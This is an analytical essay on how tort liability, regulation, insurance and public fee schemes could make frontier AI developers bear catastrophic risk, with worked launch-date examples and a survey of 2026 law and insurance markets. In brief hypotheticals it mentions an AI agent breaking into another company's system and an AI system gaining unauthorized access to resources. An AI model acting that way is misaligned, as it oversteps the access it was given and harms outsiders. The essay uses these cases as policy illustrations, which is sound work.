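A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability for an accident the same as a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

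The table applies this to a developer that has $50 billion in assets and is strictly liable for any harm. The other numbers are the same as in the main example of the launch rule.

| Total loss | Share the developer can pay | Launch date | Launch date if it could pay in full | Expected harm left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50 percent | 11.3 months | 13.6 months | $0.3 billion |
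| $1 trillion | 5 percent | 11.3 months | 21.3 months | $6.3 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.5 percent | 11.3 months | 29.0 months | $66 billion |

The developer considers only s · L, the loss it would bear itself. Once L exceeds the developer's $50 billion in assets, s is those assets divided by L, so s · L stays at $50 billion. A disaster a hundred times larger therefore wouldn't delay the launch any further, and nearly all the additional harm would fall on outsiders.

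Richer companies test longer, but each doubling of assets adds only 2.3 months. A developer worth $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's reported valuation in November, would test for 22.1 months if its owners expected a $10 trillion disaster to cost them everything. They might expect to lose much less if the company kept its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

Negligence copes better with limited assets, because a company that meets the standard escapes the whole bill. Write A for the developer's assets. With the notation of the launch rule, its cost is

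meeting the standard: (d/k) · ln(k · q₀ · L / d)

ignoring the standard: (d/k) · (1 + ln(k · q₀ · A / d))

Meeting the standard costs the developer less than risking liability only if its assets, A, exceed L/e, or about 37 percent of the loss, L. A developer with $50 billion would therefore test for the full 13.6 months to avoid liability for a $100 billion loss. It would need about $3.7 trillion before it would test for the 29.0 months required for a $10 trillion loss.

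When care costs money, as testing does, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking, with more care under strict liability. One reason is that if the company is ruined, the money it spent on care would have gone to its victims anyway. This hardly matters in the launch rule, because the developer would spend about $1 billion of its $50 billion on testing and the chance of ruin at launch is below 1 percent.

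### Who can prove it, and who is left to sue?

Even a rich developer may escape liability if victims can't show that its product caused the harm. Courts traditionally hold a company liable only if it was more likely than not the cause. Suppose a group has a 3 percent chance of carrying out an attack without AI, and a developer's model raises this to 4 percent. If an attack happens, the chance that the model made the difference is only 25 percent. The developer pays nothing, so it has no financial reason to remove the extra risk.

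Shavell's 2005 survey discusses an alternative, proportional liability, under which the developer would pay 25 percent of the damage after any attack. With a 4 percent chance of an attack, the developer's expected payment would be 1 percent of the damage, equal to the expected harm its model adds. But the court would have to know how much the model raised the risk.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that opaque AI systems and long supply chains make it difficult to prove causation, negligence or a defect. For example, a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on a model published by an American company. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, victims know whom to sue locally, but it is unclear whether the American company is also responsible.

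Raising damages can compensate for failed lawsuits. If victims win only one case in five, Shavell's formula would multiply the award by five, so that the developer's expected payment equals the harm. But the developer still can't pay more than its assets. With $50 billion, it could pay five times the damage only for losses of up to $10 billion.

After the worst disasters, there may be nobody to bring a case. In an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and losses too large for any company or insurer to cover. A law that applies only after the disaster can't make a developer pay for extinction or the collapse of the legal system, however large the developer's assets.

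### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

In the interview, Weil imagines a system with a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The expected death toll is 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion. If the system is certain to cause one smaller accident, the court should add $81 billion to the damages for it. If that accident has only a 10 percent chance of happening, the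 court would have to add $810 billion to give the developer the same expected bill.

The scheme can therefore run into the judgment-proof problem again. A developer with $50 billion can pay in full for the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe only if compensable accidents are at least 200 times as likely as the catastrophe. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, they must be at least 20 times as likely. Weil accepts that his framework would work badly if developers expected few warning accidents.

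The proposal can restrain even a developer that doesn't believe in catastrophes, if the developer believes that small accidents happen and that juries will make it pay. Juries needn't be accurate in each case, as long as their awards are about right on average. Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, which would give a more cautious insurer a say in the launch.

The most serious worry is that the scheme would reward developers for preventing the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without reducing the risk of the catastrophe itself. Weil acknowledges this in the discussion below his summary. He proposes that punitive damages depend on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. In the earlier example of ordinary and catastrophic defects, tests reduced ordinary risk ten times as fast as catastrophic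 risk, so cutting ordinary accidents by 10 percent would cut catastrophic risk by only about 1 percent. An ordinary accident in that example should therefore add little to punitive damages.

That adjustment doesn't deal with concealment. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's system and the developer finds out before anyone else. Admitting it might cost the developer a few million dollars without punitive damages and billions with them, so punitive damages give it a much stronger reason to stay quiet. California alleges that OpenAI made public only 27 of more than 80 incidents. Punitive damages could also punish concealment, and Shavell supports higher damages for anyone who tries to hide a harmful act, but this works only if the truth comes out. The proposal would therefore work better alongside a law requiring developers to report incidents, with outside evaluators who could check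 that they did.

American law doesn't yet allow what Weil proposes. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages, and courts have no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't occur. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. Legislation would also be faster, because courts can't set a rule until somebody brings a case.

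### Making competitors share the bill

Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) starts from the same limit on assets. Under his proposal, if one leading developer caused a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for, the others would have to pay the rest. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The scheme resembles the American funds through which insurers cover a failed insurer's policies.

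Six developers with $50 billion each could together pay $300 billion. That is more than twice the estimated $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina but less than 2 percent of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 is estimated to have cost the United States. Both comparisons are Friedman's. Weil points out that holding several companies liable together raises the largest harm they can pay for by less than tenfold.

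The scheme would compensate victims better, but its effect on safety is less direct. A developer deciding when to launch would still have only its own $50 billion at stake, so it would launch after 11.3 months. Friedman expects its competitors to pressure it, because they would share the bill. Even if this pressure made every developer act as though it would lose the whole $300 billion, each would test for 17.3 months. That is enough for a $300 billion disaster, but a $10 trillion one calls for 29.0 months.

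Competitors might respond with joint safety standards, outside audits and shared tools for controlling AI systems, which could bring the industry closer to a common rule. Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from competition law. But competitors might also race. A developer that considers itself the safest would have to help pay for a rival's disaster, so it would have one more reason to launch before the rival does.

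Friedman also discusses moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others share the cost. His main safeguard is that the others pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He allows for exceptions, such as when the failing company is close to an important safety breakthrough, but each exception would lower the cost of causing a disaster. The scheme also depends on courts finding somebody liable.

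### A strict-liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model law that the advocacy group published in July. The law would make leading developers strictly liable if their models caused a catastrophe, which the group defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period. The law would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and able to cause harm on that scale.

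Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by claiming that its model acted on its own. If several leading developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version. Companies that only build products on the model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

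The bill would help most with disasters that a developer could afford. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion and victims could now prove fault only one time in five. The developer expects to pay $10 billion and launches after 6.0 months. If strict liability guaranteed that victims won, it would launch after 11.3 months, which is the right date. But if the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the developer would still launch after 11.3 months, because it couldn't pay the full amount. Victims would also still have to show that the model caused the harm, which might be hard after an attack that several models could have assisted.

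The five-year limit for published weights is another compromise. A copy of the model could still cause a disaster in the sixth year, but an unlimited period might make developers unwilling to publish even fairly weak models. The institute's definition of a covered model partly addresses this second concern by excluding weaker models.

### Could liability do more harm than good?

Critics worry that liability will discourage useful innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, so companies can't predict what they will owe and may avoid activities that would benefit society. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by setting standards in advance and letting companies that meet them pay lower damages, or none.

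The launch rule gives a rough estimate of the cost of too much liability. In the earlier example where each month of delay also costs customers $100 million, a company that paid for all the harm but ignored its customers' losses would launch 2.3 months too late and raise the total cost by about $130 million. A company that bore 5 percent of the harm would launch too early and raise the total cost by about $4.5 billion. Too little liability is therefore much more expensive than too much, unless customers value early access far more than the example assumes.

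*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) makes a different objection. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover, so a developer's liability insurance would cover some of the same losses again. People pay for the duplicate cover through higher prices. They could end up worse off if strict liability makes products only slightly safer. The argument matters because Geistfeld directs a project on civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, whose publications often influence judges.

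His objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to customers. Outsiders who never buy the product don't pay its higher price directly, and their own insurance may not cover a catastrophe. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect that insurers will find ways to cover AI liability, but they too are writing about liability in general.

### When is regulation better?

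Regulation sets rules for a company before anybody is hurt. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares regulation with liability by asking who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and how much each approach costs to run.

Developers know their systems better than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation for most AI harms. Liability lets developers find the cheapest way to make a system safe, and Weil emphasises that nobody can yet give regulators a procedure that guarantees a safe AI system. But developers' knowledge is less of an advantage when a defect is undetectable, because then they don't know about it either.

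Two problems with lawsuits favour regulation for catastrophes. A developer can't pay for a $10 trillion loss, and it could avoid liability altogether. Victims may be unable to prove who caused the loss, and there may be no court left to hear them. Neither problem is serious for small accidents with identifiable victims.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after something has gone wrong. Regulators have to check companies whether or not they cause harm, as Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. But only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems, so inspecting them would cost little compared with the possible losses.

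A rough comparison shows how much the size of the loss matters. Suppose a regulator knows too little to work out the best launch date, so it requires 20 months of testing for every product. The table compares the expected total cost, including delay and harm, under this rule and under strict liability for a developer that has $50 billion.

| | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
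| Best possible launch date | $1.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Strict liability | $1.8 billion | $67.8 billion |
| Fixed 20-month rule | $2.0 billion | $7.0 billion |

The crude rule is slightly worse than liability when the loss is $100 billion, because it keeps the product off the market for too long. When the loss is $10 trillion, the rule requires nine months less testing than it should but still costs about a tenth as much as liability. A regulator can therefore make large mistakes and still do better than liability, as long as companies obey and the tests reduce the risk.

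Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack information and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also accepts a role for regulation, but disagrees with three other scholars who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators are ready. He wants any new AI regulation to state that it doesn't replace the right to sue. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's liability discount for companies that follow the rules would weaken that right, and would be bad policy wherever the rules missed the danger that caused the harm.

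The law could also charge the developer before launch. Shavell's 2005 survey suggests a tax equal to the expected harm, which a company may be able to pay even if it could never pay for the harm itself. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, a developer facing this tax would test for 29.0 months and then pay about $333 million. But the tax would depend on a risk of one in 30,000, which neither the developer nor the regulator could measure. If the regulator always underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, the developer would launch 7.7 months too early.

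### The law in December 2026

The European Union has changed its liability rules the most. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product, including outsiders who never bought it, can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. If a case is so technical that it would be excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, a court can presume either one when the claimant shows that it is likely.

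The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property and data, but only for individuals, so a company like Hugging Face can't use it to claim for a break-in. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI defects that nobody can detect before launch. The EU never adopted a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove.

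The EU's AI Act relies on fines instead of compensation. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, it is 7 percent or €35 million. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue would be about $140 million for 2025 and will be more than $1 billion for 2026. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost it far more.

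A $1 billion fine can change a company's behaviour if it doesn't depend on a disaster, even though it is tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe. Under the launch rule, a $1 billion penalty due only after a disaster would not persuade a company to test for even one month, because the first month is worthwhile only if the company has at least $1.7 billion to lose. If the company were certain to pay $1 billion for skipping a required test, it would accept up to ten months of delay instead.

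American states have concentrated on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a month's delay costs a developer $100 million, the maximum penalty for one violation equals the cost of about seven hours' delay. Another California law prevents developers from arguing in court that their AI caused the harm autonomously, much like the provision in the Future of Life Institute's bill.

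New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's disclosure law gives the victims of a catastrophe a new right to damages. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product-liability law, although developers' reports might provide some of the evidence they need.

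## Can catastrophic AI losses be insured?

Damages deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Insurance could raise that amount, and the premiums would make the developer pay something before any harm happened. But insurers cover only certain kinds of risk, and an AI catastrophe is almost the opposite of those.

### What insurers need

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a fire that costs $1 million. It expects 100 fires and $100 million in claims a year. Because the fires are independent, the number will rarely be far from 100, and $130 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99 percent of years. If investors want a 5 percent return on the extra $30 million, each shop's premium is about $10,150 a year.

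Now suppose all the shops use the same AI system, which has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $1 million loss at every shop at once. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in a single day. At the same 5 percent return, each shop would have to pay almost $60,000, about six times as much as before.

Insurers look for many similar, independent risks, a maximum loss they can afford, and a record of how often losses happen and how large they are. They also need to know roughly as much about the risk as the customer does. Otherwise the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy, and customers can become careless once they are insured (moral hazard).

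An AI catastrophe meets none of these conditions. There are only a few leading developers, and each new model differs from the last. Losses would not be independent, because thousands of businesses use the same models. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world at once. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats that outage as a preview of what a faulty AI model could do. The maximum loss could exceed the capital of the whole insurance industry.

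Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on. If a $100 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the fair premium is $1 billion a year, but if the chance is 0.01 percent, it is $10 million. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help an insurer choose between these prices, because that outcome is 90 percent likely at the higher risk and 99.9 percent likely at the lower one.

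Developers also know more about their models than insurers do. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, so insurers can't examine it properly. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the American government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. These estimates could show how large the claims from a given disaster would be, but insurers would still have to guess how likely the disaster was.

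Even everyday uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, are hard to insure. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, checked them against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. They passed one, failed three and raised significant problems on the other five.

### How a premium changes the launch date

Insurance can make a developer test longer or hardly at all, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. The table applies the launch rule to a developer with $50 billion in assets that is strictly liable for a possible $100 billion loss. The other numbers are unchanged.

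| Insurance | Launch date | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 months | 0.67 percent |
| Full cover, flat premium | At once | 20 percent |
| Cover above the first $5 billion, flat premium | 3.7 months | 6.7 percent |
| Full cover, premium equal to the expected loss at launch | 13.6 months | 0.33 percent |

With a flat premium and full cover, the developer pays the same whether it tests or not, so it launches immediately. If it has to pay the first $5 billion of losses itself, it tests for a few months. If the premium equals the expected loss, the premium starts at $20 billion and falls by about $5.2 billion after the first month of testing. The developer keeps testing until another month would cost more than it saves, by which time the premium is down to $333 million. It then launches on the date that is best for society, even though it could not pay for the disaster itself.

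This works only if the insurer can measure the residual risk. An insurer that can't see how well a developer tests has to charge careful and careless developers the same, which brings back the flat premium. A sensible insurer would refuse to sell the policy, because if it charged $333 million expecting the developer to test for 13.6 months, and the developer launched immediately, its expected claims would be $20 billion.

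### The exclusions of 2026

Most recent changes in AI insurance affect businesses that use AI, not model developers. These businesses usually have general liability insurance, which pays when a company injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs such as defamation. Older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover.

In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional forms that exclude generative AI, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another removes only personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

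*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, quotes the definition of generative AI that all three exclusion forms use. It covers machine-learning systems that can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code. A system that only sorts or scores things might escape the exclusion, although "responses" is vague. The forms apply to general liability policies, not to separate cyber or professional liability policies, and a form takes effect only when an insurer adds it to a policy.

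By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed with state regulators to use these forms or their own versions (Rosanes 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions, and regulators approved over 80 percent of the requests.

The headline of Rosanes's article overstates its evidence. The article cites 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states, but these are regulatory filings that permit insurers to use a form, and they don't show how many policies contain one. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout so far as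 limited.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions for other policies. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors, applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could therefore lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that very broad wording can work against insurers, because courts interpret ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour.

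Insurance brokers, who earn their living by arranging cover, dislike these broad exclusions. John Doyle, the head of the broker Marsh, said that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

An exclusion can either help or hurt outsiders. A business that could afford the damages has more reason to be careful once it loses its cover, but a small business might go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. The small business may also be unable to recover the money from the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to a business customer to what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Outsiders never signed the contract, so they can still try to sue OpenAI directly.

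Specialist insurers are beginning to offer the missing cover. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover that pays out when an AI model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers errors by AI systems, up to $25 million per customer. Testudo, which launched in January 2026, insures businesses that use other companies' generative AI, but not the companies that develop it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and requires its customers to pass an outside safety assessment with quarterly tests.

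These policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover a model only if the customer has listed it and uses it for its stated purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That exclusion could apply to almost any large language model.

### What developers can buy

OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, the head of Testudo, says the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*).

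Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Insurance this small hardly affects when a developer launches. Suppose OpenAI's insurer set the premium on its $300 million policy to match the risk exactly, starting from the launch rule's 20 percent. A month of testing would cut the premium by about $16 million, but the delay would cost $100 million. The policy would also do little to make the company careless. A developer with $50 billion at stake would launch less than a day earlier if an insurer took over $300 million of it.

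OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. A captive can help a developer set money aside, but unless it passes some of the risk on to outside insurers, the developer still bears the whole loss and no independent insurer has assessed the risk.

### Could insurers regulate developers?

Insurers have made other industries safer. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of many American fire laws. Car insurers pay for crash tests that have influenced car design. If AI developers needed insurance to operate, insurers might similarly demand tests, inspect safety controls and refuse to cover a dangerous launch.

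Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. If every company already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse. Insurers can help where companies are careless for other reasons, such as limited assets, a race for market share, overconfident founders or the hope of a government bailout.

Trout concludes that insurers can add the most when a rare disaster hits outsiders, because market discipline is weakest there, and the least when a product injures its own customers, who already punish careless companies. The event studies of polluters support this view. Trout also cites some direct evidence that compulsory insurance can help. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling found that a mandate improved outcomes among companies that would otherwise have been judgment-proof.

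The record of cyber insurance is a reason not to expect too much of AI insurance. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and often reimbursed ransom payments, which may have financed more attacks. The market grew, but the insurers did little to make their customers safer.

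Competition could be even more harmful for catastrophe cover, because an insurer can be judgment-proof too. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion sells a $100 billion policy. It can lose only $10 billion, so it can profitably charge a tenth of the fair premium. The developer would then test for 6.0 months instead of 13.6. If the disaster is rare, the insurer could appear well run for decades. Regulators try to prevent this by requiring insurers to hold enough capital, but they too would need to know how likely the disaster is.

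Trout therefore doesn't expect the market to solve the problem by itself. Trout recommends making insurance compulsory for the few leading developers, but only for catastrophic risks, and banning pure captives. Ideally, the cover would come from a single specialist insurer that the developers jointly own, which would stop them from shopping around for lower standards. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a similar jointly owned insurer that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Trout works for AIUC, which might gain from such a requirement, although AIUC didn't fund the research.

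A jointly owned insurer would still have only the money that its members and their reinsurers put in, so it would reach much the same limit as shared residual liability. It would also depend on liability law, so it would have little reason to charge for a risk if victims couldn't prove causation. Trout adds that insurance can discourage carelessness but not deliberate attacks, such as a criminal using a model to do harm.

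### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had a similar insurance problem in the 1950s. Private insurers wouldn't cover a reactor accident at a price electricity companies could pay, so Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. It has since extended the law to 2065.

The Act now provides compensation in two layers. At the rates set in 2024, private insurers cover the first $500 million of damage from an accident at each site. If that runs out, the owner of every commercial reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage beyond it.

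The effect on safety is ambiguous. The pooled charge gives every owner a reason to worry about other owners' reactors, but a careful owner pays the same charge as the one that caused the accident. If a company's only reactor caused $16 billion of damage, the company would pay only about 1 percent of that through the pool, although it would probably lose the plant as well.

The history of nuclear power doesn't settle the question either. Congress added the pooled charges to the Price-Anderson Act in 1975, but the operators didn't set up an institute to inspect one another's plants until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Federal inspectors supervised the plants throughout, so it is hard to separate their effect from the Act's.

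The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, like that required of nuclear operators. An industry report from July 2026, summarised by CSIS, outlines a version in which private insurance would cover about the first $500 million of losses, and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars would cover losses beyond that. CSIS would have the federal government pay only for losses that exceed both layers, so that developers and insurers would lose their own money first.

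The nuclear comparison has limits. CSIS notes that reactors are in known locations and an accident happens in one place, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different countries. That makes it harder to define the event that would trigger a payout. Enforcing developers' payments into the pool might be easier, because there are fewer leading AI developers than reactors. Still, a pool of $30 billion would cover only 0.3 percent of a $10 trillion loss.

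### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets and pays them a high yearly return. If the disaster specified in the bond happens, the money goes towards the losses and the investors don't get it back. Because the money is set aside from the start, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

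AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers. A developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. Regulators could also require licensed developers to hold a minimum amount of cover.

The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year. They would want an extra four to six times that amount for a risk this unfamiliar, so the yearly price would be 10 to 14 percent of the cover. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests that this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

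At that size, the safety surcharge would be a weak incentive. Suppose a developer has $100 million of cover and could cut its premium from 14 to 10 percent of that cover by improving its safety. It would save $4 million a year, which is the cost of about 29 hours of delay if each month of delay costs $100 million. With $1 billion of cover, it would save $40 million a year, the cost of about 12 days of delay. The surcharge might lead a developer to improve its record-keeping but not to postpone a launch by several months.

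The bonds would also need a clear rule for when to pay out. A court judgment would identify the responsible developer accurately but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to resources, would be faster but might not match the harm. The bonds could instead pay out when industry-wide AI losses passed a set level, which would avoid disputes over blame but weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

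An AI Frontiers article argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also decline to buy because they had no data, or because a disaster would probably reduce the value of their AI shares at the same time, as the article acknowledges.

### A fee before the launch

If private money is too limited, the government could provide the cover. One proposal would require developers to pay a fee based on their risk into a public programme, which would promise to pay for losses too large to insure. Like Shavell's tax on expected harm, the fee would give developers the same reason to test as the perfectly priced premium in the table.

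Because there are no past disasters on which to base the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, which can make honesty the best strategy even when nobody can check who is right.

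Developers would still have a strong motive to understate the risk. For a $10 trillion loss, cutting the agreed estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 30,000 would lower the fee from $1 billion to $333 million. Rewards for honesty would have to outweigh that saving, although a single developer would have little influence in a large survey. Even honest experts could share a mistaken belief.

The proposal would use the fees to help fund safety research through quadratic financing, which gives most support to projects that several developers want. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million comes from the public fund. If a single developer gives the whole $4 million, the project gets no public money. This helps pay for research that would benefit everyone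 but that no developer would fund alone.

A government could borrow several trillion dollars to compensate victims, but many of the taxpayers who repaid the debt would be victims too. No scheme could compensate for the harms that Weil considers non-compensable, such as human extinction, or for a disaster that destroyed the state providing the cover. The fee for cover can still reduce the risk of such losses, because a developer has to pay it before launching.

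If a life is worth $10 million, as in Weil's example, human extinction would be a loss of about $80 quadrillion. With the launch rule's other numbers, a developer that paid a fee equal to the expected loss would test for 59 months, until the risk was about four in a billion. Clean tests could never confirm a risk that low, so the fee would depend on experts' judgement. If they put the risk at one in a million, the fee would be $80 billion, about as much as Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026, and a developer that couldn't raise that much would be unable to launch.
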